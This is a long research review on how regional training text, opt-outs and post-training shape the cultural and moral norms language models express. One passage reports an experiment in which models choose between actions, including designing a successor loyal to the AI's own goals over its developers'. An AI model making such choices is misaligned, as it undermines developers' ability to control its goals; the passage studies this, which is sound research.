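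These are small shifts on a five-point scale. Neither would pass the stricter threshold usual when testing three models at once (a p-value of about 0.0167), though Claude's, at 0.017, comes very close. If the shifts are real, they count against the idea that each language carries its speakers' norms into any model. The three developers keep their training data secret, but all of them presumably used a lot of public web text in these languages, and two of the models still moved in opposite directions. Differences in post-training are a plausible explanation.

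The audit's results by country only partly fit the formula. Nigeria, where the prompts were in English, had a gap of 1.85 points, more than twice India's 0.82, although the two countries have similar scores on the audit's survey scale. The formula would predict a larger gap for a country that shares its language with richer ones, but a single pair of countries is weak evidence. Japan is a counterexample, because it has its own language and a large web, yet all three models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than surveys show. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes in the training data, which the audit could not examine.

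Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) covered far more languages in *Clash of Languages*. They had 11 models write about 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral, for a total of almost 74,000. The researchers then calculated where the neutral passages lay between the other two groups. If a model's neutral Thai text on AI regulation resembles its case against regulation, while its neutral English text resembles its case in favour, its "neutral point" differs between the two languages.

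Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, while the choice of model accounted for only 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. But systematic variation made up only 12% of all the variation. The rest came from differences between passages with the same model, language and topic, mainly because each passage had a differently worded prompt.

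The 11 models had much the same pattern. The average of any ten predicted the remaining one with a mean correlation of 0.61. This may be because they all learned from similar web text in each language, which would support the idea that a language's text matters whoever builds the model. But every model also received the same translated prompts, so an odd word choice in the Thai version would have affected all of them. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.28.

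The differences between languages did not follow any obvious cultural pattern. Amayuelas and colleagues compared these differences with World Values Survey answers on 11 topics and found no significant correlation on any topic, though with only 16 languages the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They also checked whether languages from the same "civilisation", as defined by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, resembled one another. The most similar pairs included languages from different civilisations, such as Spanish and Russian, and Hindi and Swahili.

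Some studies find that language brings out local values. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in a 2024 study of Egypt and the United States that models match a culture better when prompted in its main language. Prompting in a language may therefore bring out its speakers' norms in some cases, but the wider comparisons give no reason to expect this in general.

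### Models built in India, the Arab world and China

Regional models should be a more direct test, because their developers deliberately add local text. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones. When the questions were in English and named no country, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was on the cultural map described in the previous section.

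The team also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they calculated

(similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

which is 1 when the model leans as far as possible toward Indian opinion and −1 when it leans as far as possible toward American opinion. No model leaned significantly toward India. Sarvam-M, an Indian model that had done comparatively well on the map, averaged −0.22, further toward American opinion than the French model it was built from. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, it gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. In the survey, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans chose that answer.

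Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models' scores toward India by only 0.06 on average. Two of the six models then leaned toward Indian opinion by a statistically significant amount, with scores of 0.07 and 0.04. So Hindi text may have had a weak influence.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of Indian text than they seem, because most of the Indian models are global models with some further training. Agarwal and colleagues found that much of the added material was English instruction data that software had translated into Indian languages, so the developers had mainly added American text in Hindi. A few thousand native Hindi articles could hardly outweigh the web text that the original model had learned from. Krutrim-2 also leaned toward American opinion. The researchers believe an Indian company trained it from scratch, but they could not say how much of its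 training text Indians had written.

Text written directly in the local language can also have a foreign outlook. For this point, the LessWrong essay in the first section relied on *Having Beer after Prayer?* by Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023). They took Arabic sentences from Twitter that clearly had an Arab setting, removed a name, food, drink or similar item, and checked whether models gave a higher probability to Arab or Western replacements. The models preferred the Western item in 40% to 65% of comparisons. Models trained only on Arabic did better than most multilingual ones, but still had the problem.

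A score near 50% means that a model has no overall preference, so "Western bias" is a slightly misleading name for it. The models instead failed to account for the setting, scoring about the same whether or not the sentence hinted at Arab culture.

To find the cause, Naous and colleagues trained simple word-sequence models on six Arabic collections. Models trained on Arabic Wikipedia made Western choices most often, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects. International news came second and general web pages third, perhaps because many web pages are machine translations. Models trained on local news and tweets made Western choices least often. If Arab newspapers opted out and Wikipedia stayed, the names and foods in the remaining Arabic text would probably become more Western. The study didn't test whether moral judgements would change too.

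*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models working in Arabic recognised Western names and terms better than Arab ones, but that the gap was much smaller in English. A model may therefore handle local and Western culture more evenly in a foreign language than in the region's own. If so, the loss of local text would do less harm to users who write in English.

Most of the Indian models were adapted from global ones, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train their own from scratch. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* compared five Chinese models with five American ones on a 24-question survey of cultural values, which the models answered as average people from 20 countries. The Chinese models matched American values more closely than they matched Chinese values, and more closely than the American models did. Prompts in Chinese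 moved the American models closer to Chinese values but moved the Chinese models further from them.

The same study found that models matched a country better if its main language made up more of the web. This is limited evidence that more text means better alignment, because the correlation depends heavily on the United States, which is far ahead of every other country on both measures. The researchers also counted all English web content toward the US figure, wherever it was written.

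Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4 and a Chinese model 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences. On individualism, GPT-4 scored 1.21 and the Chinese model −0.89, each close to the values of its home country. Such prompts may well bring out differences that a questionnaire would miss. But the researchers tested only two models, asked each question once, and were vague about which Chinese model they used. Their results name Baidu's ERNIE Bot, while their methods section gives ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples.

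Shahid (2026) suggests in *Computational Orientalism* that a model's origin affects its outlook only if its training data is largely cut off from Western text, which could explain how both sets of results are right. Shahid's own test fits this explanation. Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi trained partly on Arabic text, described the Middle East from a Western standpoint more often than GPT-4 did. Falcon3-7B is probably much smaller than GPT-4, though, and a single AI model did all the scoring. If Shahid is right, a region's text has little influence on a model's norms when it is a small part of a mostly Western corpus, so removing some of it would have little effect.

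### Knowing customs without sharing norms

The link between training text and a model's answers about a culture is clearest for customs. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the open model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality would probably eat or wear. They collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 cultures. They then used a method called MEMOED to search the training data for documents that named the culture and the food or garment close together, without mentioning other cultures much more often. If the documents for an item linked it to one culture far more than to others, the researchers counted that link as memorised.

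By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes came from memorised links. Cultures that appeared often in the training data had many such links, and some rare ones had none. The other items were often generic, such as T-shirts, or came from another culture, such as kimonos for Koreans.

This kind of knowledge should fade if opt-outs make a culture rarer in the data, but opt-outs by people from that culture may matter less than expected. MEMOED counts only documents that name the culture, and people seldom name their own. An Indonesian cook who writes for Indonesians has no reason to call a dish Indonesian, but a foreign travel writer does. Outsiders may therefore write many of the documents that connect a dish to Indonesia, and those documents would remain if Indonesian sites withdrew.

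A model that knows a region's customs doesn't automatically express its norms. Sarvam-M answered 79% of factual questions about Indian customs correctly, even though its opinions leaned toward American ones. Agarwal and colleagues also had Indian volunteers write short essays with its suggestions. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian, and it suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the prompt stated that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, so the model had the knowledge but didn't use it by default.

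*The Culture Within* (2026) offers a way to test whether a model lacks knowledge of a local norm or fails to apply it, using 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Some versions of a scenario give only the country, while others add the true local norm or a false one. An opt-out study would need a similar test, because opt-outs could reduce what a model knows about a region without changing the advice it gives there, or the reverse.

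### What existing models can show about removal

None of these studies compares a model with and without a region's text. The models' Hindi and English training differed in the amount of text, its subjects, how much of it was translated and how much post-training developers did. Any of these differences could explain why models match Hindi speakers less well. The evidence from regional models is similarly limited, because adding translated text to a finished model poorly approximates removing local writing before training.

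In these comparisons, models already express norms that fit many regions badly, even in the local language and even when a local company built the model. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about opt-outs, in which each language's text carries its speakers' norms and a model reproduces them until the text disappears.

That poor fit has at least three possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about removing or adding local text. Local text may contain few clear judgements, or post-training may override them, so removing it would hardly affect a model's norms. It may be so scarce that it has almost no influence now, so further losses would change little but a large addition could help. Or it may be the only thing that keeps the fit from being worse, so every withdrawal would do some harm. All three would produce roughly the same survey scores in today's models,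 so telling them apart requires changing the local text used in training while keeping everything else about the model the same.

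## What happens to a model when a body of text is added or removed?

Researchers can isolate the effect of training text with an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without one part of the data. Ablations take a lot of computing. Norway's Mímir project used 270,000 hours of processor time on 17 models. An opt-out study would need to remove a region's text and test the resulting model's norms. Most of the closest experiments have either removed creators' text and tested skills, or changed text on a single subject and tested attitudes.

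### Removing publishers' text and testing skills

The Norwegian project began with a complaint much like ANI's. In late 2023, organisations representing Norway's publishers told the government they wanted compensation if developers trained models on their works. The Ministry of Culture asked the National Library to find out what those works contribute to a model. The library has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers, and the rightholders agreed to let researchers train models on these texts.

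*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on two datasets. The base dataset had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports and similar sources. The extended dataset added 26 billion words from publishers' books and newspapers. To keep the balance between languages, it also added about 16 billion words of mostly foreign-language text, for a total of 82 billion. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch on each dataset. Both models processed the same number of tokens, so the base model went through its dataset about three times and the extended model about twice.

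The researchers tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summarising, reading comprehension and quiz questions. They also trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on one kind of publishers' text at a time.

| Publishers' text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All of it, from the start of training | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers, afterwards | +6.52% |
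| Newspapers, afterwards | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian and newspapers, afterwards | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books, afterwards | +3.22% |
| Fiction, afterwards | −1.40% |

The models that received text afterwards trained about 16% longer than the base model, which may explain some of their gains. The extra training can't explain why newspapers helped so much more than fiction, because those two models had the same number of extra steps. A Norwegian opt-out would therefore do more harm to models if newspapers left than if fiction did, and newspapers are the publishers most likely to refuse.

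The gap nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English, and trained it further on each dataset. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have already learned from so much text that more of it added little, or that its developer may have trained it on some of the same Norwegian material. If the second explanation is right, the Mistral comparison did not test what happens without publishers' text. The gap also shrank after the team tuned the models on nearly 5,000 example instructions.

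After hearing the project's results, some rightholders challenged the agreements under which the base dataset included their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words, or 2.5% of that dataset, and trained new models without them, one from scratch and one from Mistral. The new models performed about as well as the old ones, at least on skills. This is a rare case of a developer retraining after creators in one country withdrew their text.

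None of the tasks measured whether a model agreed with Norwegians about right and wrong. The closest was a test of bias against social groups, which the researchers combined with a test of truthfulness. The paper's text names the extended Mistral-based model as the best on this combined measure, but its ranking table puts the base version first. A less biased model is also not necessarily closer to Norwegian opinion. The result for fiction is similarly uninformative about norms. Novels are full of people judging one another's marriages and families, but tests of translation or grammar don't measure what a model learns from those judgments.

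The English experiment by Fan and colleagues is closer to an actual opt-out because they removed the sites that had refused. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One used the full corpus, one left out the opted-out sites (8% of tokens), and one left out both those sites and the 1,158 news publishers mentioned earlier. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, their average scores were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, respectively.

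Scores on single tests moved more. On Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they were 52.2, 57.5 and 55.2. Removing text is unlikely to have improved a model's grasp of pronouns by five points, so this swing suggests how much scores can vary by chance when researchers train only one model of each kind. The test closest to measuring norms was Social IQA, which covers how people behave and react in everyday situations. The scores there were 40.4, 41.5 and 40.5, again with no sign of a loss. But Social IQA tests whether a model understands people, which it can do without sharing their norms.

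Fan and colleagues think the republished articles mentioned earlier protected the models from the effects of removing opted-out sites. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a page on the New York Times site, and 0.267% still did after the researchers removed the opted-out sites. Facts also survive in other outlets' reports on the same events. The researchers had expected news to help with questions about recent changes and political claims, but the model without news did no worse on them. They suspect many smaller publishers that hadn't opted out made up for the large ones that had.

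The model trained without opted-out sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims that people had written to fool a model. The team also took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and ran a final training stage with and without the opted-out medical sites. Including them raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. On 1,000 factual questions drawn from New York Times articles, accuracy was 28.9% with the full corpus and 27.5% without the opted-out sites, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

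The medical result suggests that losses are greatest where few other sites carry the same material. Local moral debate may be more like medicine than general news, since few other sites copy what people write on forums and advice pages. The experiment also slightly reduced the share of news articles and increased the share of personal blogs. Blogs contain many opinions, so a questionnaire about norms might have detected a difference that the skills tests missed.

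Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. Larger models retain more of their training text, so they may lose more when text is removed. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

### Adding one-sided text and testing attitudes

Experiments on attitudes give different results. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested how learning from news scripted by the Chinese government affects a model. From earlier research, they had 530,694 newspaper articles traceable to government scripts.

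They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, because it had seen very little Chinese and almost certainly no scripted news. They then continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
- a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, a dataset made from Common Crawl, without the state-coordinated text

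All versions then received the same English instruction tuning. The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the instruction tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to the government.

After 6,400 scripted articles, the new model won almost 80% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. The unscripted articles covered similar subjects in the same years, so the subject of the news can't account for the whole effect. The uniform message of the scripts probably added to it.

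The 80% measures how often answers changed direction and gives little indication of how much they changed. Answers to the question of whether China is an autocracy give some idea of the size of the change. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted state articles answered no and called the system a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

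The effect was strongest in Chinese but carried over to other languages, including English. It was larger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in Korean. This fits the idea in the previous section that a model stores some judgements with a language and transfers others between languages. If so, one-sided text in a small language would mostly affect the people who use that language.

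Commercial models have probably learned from the same material. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX (1.64%) to scripted news or to articles from a Communist Party study app. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, as the New York Times articles had, so a developer who blocked every official site would still collect most of this text.

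If that text influences commercial models, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In a blind test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The difference between languages was larger in bigger models. With an AI judge, the share of Chinese answers rated more favourable rose from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o.

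The team then looked for the same pattern in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. They asked four commercial models roughly 130 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its language tended to be compared with those in English. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison, and it didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

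This audit found a correlation, as the paper notes. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and citizens who fear punishment may write favourably about their government without a script from the state. The result would then still be an effect of local text, but not of state media in particular.

The results don't depend on one old model. Waight and colleagues repeated the training experiment with Llama 3.1, and they maintain a companion website with replications of the memorisation tests, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country audit on newer models. Their main reservation is that nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and no one has a commercial model trained without state media for comparison. Their list of scripted articles is also incomplete, so they may be underestimating how much scripted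 text the data contains.

The experiment shows that a fairly small body of text can change the attitudes a model expresses to speakers of one language. But it concerned opinions about a government, which people may hold separately from their views on divorce or duties to parents, and it added text, whereas an opt-out would remove it.

### Removing text and testing attitudes

One recent ablation removed text and measured something like values, though not regional values. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether models behave badly because they were trained on so many stories about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of mostly English web text and varied only the content about AI.

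The test had 4,174 scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the option the team called misaligned 45% of the time on the main set of questions. For another model, the team filtered out text about AI, which made up about 9% of the corpus, and repeated other documents to keep the size the same. This model chose the misaligned option 31% of the time.

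Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When about 1% of the training data consisted of artificial documents about AI systems that made the good choice, the rate of bad choices dropped from 45% to 9%. Those documents described situations like the ones in the test, which could have made it too easy, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions with no matching documents. An equal amount of text about AI systems that made the bad choice had little effect, raising the rate to 51% on the first set and leaving it at 40% on the second. One plausible reason is that the web already contains many stories about dangerous machines and very few about machines that behave as they should.

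The researchers did only one training run for each condition, so some of the difference may be chance, but a drop from 45% to 31% is much larger than the changes in Fan and colleagues' average scores. The drop is direct evidence that removing text can change the attitudes a model expresses. Part of the effect remained after post-training.

The filter in this experiment removed most text on one subject, whoever wrote it, which is much harsher than an opt-out. An opt-out removes everything certain people wrote but leaves other writers' text on the same subjects. To cause a comparable loss of text about divorce in a region, nearly everyone who writes about it, including outsiders, would have to opt out. The models also answered as AI assistants after being trained on text about AI assistants, so the text described their own role. A model that advises a woman in Lucknow would not have text that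 describes its role so directly.

Some developers leave all modern writing out of a model's training data. De Cock warned that a model limited to out-of-copyright books would absorb the attitudes of their time, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained Polish models from scratch on text from before 1918, gives a small demonstration. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a hostile stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", wrote a birth notice. These samples are too few to show how often such attitudes surface, and the wording of the first prompt made them likely.

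A better comparison may come from talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. Its twin, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, has the same architecture but was trained on modern web pages. *Introducing talkie* compares the two on language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. Giving both the same survey questions would show how much a model's norms change when nearly all of its training text changes, which would set an upper limit on the effect of opt-outs.

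*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) looked for a link between text and attitudes without training any models. It measured the stances on eight policy issues in open training datasets and compared them with the stances of models trained on that data. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models was 0.88, but with only eight issues, the true correlation could be much weaker. The people who write guidelines and rate answers in post-training may also share the majority view on the web, in which case the stances would match even if the text had little influence.

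At least one developer has removed a region's text because of the attitudes it expressed. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian language technology company Tilde. The team first blocked websites that are under EU sanctions or on lists of disinformation sources. These included the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at AI training data than at human readers.

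The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. The team sorted it into 200 groups by topic and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the web text reflects what people are allowed to say more than what they think. In the other languages the team used, people can publish competing views.

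The argument has some force, but the filter couldn't distinguish one view from another. A Russian exile's essay against the war and a state broadcaster's defence of it use many of the same words, so both could fall into a deleted group. The paper acknowledges that the filtering may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from public discussion on forums. When a user asks in Russian about gay rights, the model must now rely more on what it learned in other languages. Critics of opt-outs fear this same substitution, which the developer chose deliberately here.

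TildeOpen could have been a good test of whether such a removal changes norms, but the team couldn't afford to train a second version with the deleted text and hadn't tested the model for political or cultural bias. Most bias tests are in English and reflect American society, and the team didn't think translated versions would give valid results for Latvians or Estonians. So the filtering shows that developers expect this kind of text to influence a model's attitudes, but it doesn't measure that influence.

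### Why attitudes can move when skills don't

Skills look more stable than attitudes partly because of the experiments people chose to run. Fan and colleagues removed a modest amount of varied text, while Waight and colleagues added one-sided text. Removing enough text weakens skills too. The Norwegian publishers' works made up almost a third of the extended dataset, and the model trained without them did noticeably worse.

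There is also reason to expect that removing text affects a model's norms differently from its factual knowledge. A model can learn the year in which a divorce law changed from any surviving source, so losing half of the sources may not matter. Its view of divorce depends more on the balance between writers who approve and writers who disapprove. Removing text can change that balance even if every fact and argument remains somewhere in the data.

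The effect of new text on the balance depends on how one-sided the new text is and how much text on the subject the model has already been trained on. Suppose 40% of the existing documents on some practice approve of it, and the model is then trained on 100 more. The figures below are invented and assume that all documents have equal weight.

| Existing documents on the subject | Approval before | After 100 documents that all approve | After 100 documents of which 60 approve |
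|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| 200 | 40% | 60% | 46.7% |

Adding text shifts a model a lot only when the text is one-sided and the model's training data contained little text of that kind. Both were true of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text and was then given thousands of articles with the same message. Waight and colleagues name similar conditions for an institution to influence a model: it publishes a lot, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. They also examined official vaccination advice in dozens of countries and found signs that public health bodies can influence models in the same way.

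Removing text shifts the balance of views only if the creators who leave differ from those who stay, as in the earlier example of unmarried couples. A country's newspapers usually disagree about many things, which limits how far their opt-outs can shift that balance on average.

Opt-outs pose a greater risk when the text that remains is one-sided. Imagine a small language with 300 documents about its government. Independent writers produced 200, of which 20% are favourable, and state media produced 100, all favourable. Overall, 46.7% of the documents favour the government. If half of the independent writers opt out, the figure rises to 60%, even though the state has published nothing new. Controlled outlets already make up a growing share of the state media pages in English web crawls. Together with the Chinese experiment, this makes a shift toward official views in some languages more plausible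 than the general drift toward Western views that the LessWrong essay predicted. No experiment has tested for this shift by removing the independent text.

### Adding text late and never having had it

Most of these experiments added text to a model that had already finished most of its training. There are several reasons not to assume that leaving text out would have an equal and opposite effect. Even if adding scripted news makes a model more favourable to a government, leaving that news out might not make it less favourable by the same amount.

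Text at the end of training tends to have more influence, because later batches can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Waight and colleagues note that this applies to their own experiment, in which the model was trained on the scripted news immediately before instruction tuning. In a commercial model's pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

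Tice and colleagues found that, before post-training, models given the artificial documents only near the end changed more than models given about ten times as many throughout training. Experiments that add documents late may therefore overstate the effect those documents have when a developer includes them from the start, and so overstate the harm of losing them.

Adding text to a trained model can also understate the text's importance. If the model has already learned from a newspaper, or from copies of its stories, adding the newspaper's archive will seem to achieve little. This may have happened with Mistral in Norway. The amount of earlier training matters as well. Fan and colleagues compared both approaches, and regarded adding refused text late as an approximation of leaving it out from the beginning that takes less compute. The opted-out medical sites didn't improve answers about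 biomedical research after 90 billion tokens of ordinary training (57.0 with them and 57.4 without), but they did after 1.6 trillion.

Timing could matter for actual opt-outs too. Many developers save the text they consider best for the last part of pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with a smaller, higher-quality dataset. If a developer would have included a region's newspapers in that final stage, losing them could affect the model more than their small share of all tokens suggests. A village forum that blocked crawlers would probably have appeared only in the main web text, where losing the same number of words would make less difference.

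## Can later training or prompting restore a region's norms?

Developers continue to change a model's values after pretraining, so a gap in its web text may make little difference to the norms its users encounter. Some evidence supports this objection. In the Norwegian project, the gap between models with and without publishers' text shrank after the team tuned both on example instructions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites Rozado's finding that most chat models lean left on political tests, while versions without post-training are comparatively neutral. Post-training changes values, but the objection holds only if it also produces much the same answers whatever text a model learned from first, and nobody has tested that with a region's text.

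### What each stage of post-training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They adapted the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

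Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The team compared two popular sets of examples: WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains model-generated tasks and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The models learned these stances from their examples, although neither set was designed to teach views on immigration. Of the relevant answers, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

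The Llama and Qwen models come from different companies and learned from different web text, yet both became more neutral after training on WildChat. This is the study's strongest evidence for the objection.

The next stage is preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two widely used datasets and concluded that this stage hardly changes a model's values. Their conclusion fits the results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but it is too strong for climate change, where one method raised support by 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration.

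The stage usually has little effect because the better and worse answers in these datasets tend to take the same stance and differ in length or tone. To check this, the team generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a value and the other opposing it. With these pairs, the effect depended strongly on the training method. A method called DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the opposing answers were. PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, changed support by 2 points at most.

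A developer could therefore use preference data to teach a model a region's norms, but only if the paired responses differ on those norms and the training method allows the model's values to change. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so their experiment can't show how far preference training would make up for regional text missing from pretraining.

### How tuning can enlarge a small imbalance

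If a few thousand example answers can set a model's values, the mix of opinions in them matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built training sets in which the share of answers from one group varied from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models on them. They counted the questions on which a model's answer matched each group's majority.

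On questions the training had covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training examples. Among questions where its answer matched either group, one Llama model sided with Democrats 72% of the time when 60% of the examples were Democratic, and 26% of the time when 40% were. The exaggeration was weaker on questions the training hadn't covered. It nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although their answers still followed the mix of examples.

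The team also tried to undo a preference a Llama model had already learned. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of answers removed the preference, however strong it was. DPO on a balanced mix left it almost unchanged, and removed it only when a clear majority of the answers opposed it. Some training sequences that included GRPO, which rewards the better of a model's own answers, could not restore balance with any mix. Supervised fine-tuning was the most dependable way to correct a slant, but it was also among the methods that exaggerated one most.

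A model that a developer has tuned toward a region's norms might lose them in a later update, judging by an experiment by Liu and colleagues. After three stages of training, they trained the models further on answers from the group each model disagreed with. Models that had kept the same preference throughout switched on 25% to 28% of questions, while models whose original preference had been reversed along the way switched back on 62% to 83%.

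When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options but kept the numbers running upward, the effect of the mix usually reversed too, so the models must have learned, in part, a preference for high or low numbers rather than the groups' values. The groups were also American, and nobody has repeated the experiment with countries.

The results also vary by chance. The team repeated the political experiment with three random seeds, and the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and method. That is usually larger than the two-point shift in the earlier example of unmarried couples.

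Post-training can also bring in another model's norms. Liu and colleagues used slanted Llama models as teachers, training smaller models on their answers to maths, general knowledge and pronoun questions. Pairs of teachers with opposite slants differed by 62.8 points on average, and their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, though the students had seen no opinions. The effect was small, but developers often train on model-written answers that do contain opinions, such as those in WildChat. A model could then take on norms from the web text its teacher was trained on, as well as from its own.

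### Why Chinese models still answer like Americans

The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, so Chinese developers have a legal reason to control their models' values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. It used a questionnaire on moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce can be justified.

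All the models that could be scored answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, this lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese made little difference. The survey questions are better evidence than the moral questionnaire. On the questionnaire, even the average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese participants, though the models leaned further toward Americans.

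Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, uses this result to explain why models made similar moral judgements in Mandarin and Danish. He asked six models in nine languages to rate acts such as paying an official informally for a permit. People who live with unreliable institutions may judge such acts more leniently, and he expected models to pick up that attitude from those people's languages. Denmark and China were the furthest apart on his measures of corruption, rule of law and press freedom, yet the Danish and Mandarin ratings were almost the same. He concludes that post-training pulls Mandarin answers toward a Western baseline.

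The study gives only weak support for that conclusion. Across all nine languages, the correlation between institutional and moral differences was 0.158 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.517 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to leave Chinese out after seeing the data. He also did not compare the Mandarin ratings with those of Chinese people, so the claim about a Western baseline depends on the work of Haslett and colleagues.

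He also suggests that post-training hides differences between languages only when a question contains obvious cues. When the scenarios stated outright that an institution had failed, answers differed between languages only slightly more than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas. When the scenarios left this unsaid, answers differed significantly more than they did for those dilemmas. But his planned main test, which compared the stated and unstated versions, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). If he is right, a model could answer a direct question about bribery the same way in every language and still show the influence of its training text in everyday advice.

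Chinese developers may have worked on some subjects and neglected others. In Mandarin, the Chinese model DeepSeek judged acts involving institutions more strictly than Western models did, but not personal dilemmas. In English the difference was much smaller. Powdthavee attributes this to political content moderation. A company may carefully tune its model's answers about corruption but leave its answers about divorce to reflect the web text and borrowed examples it was trained on.

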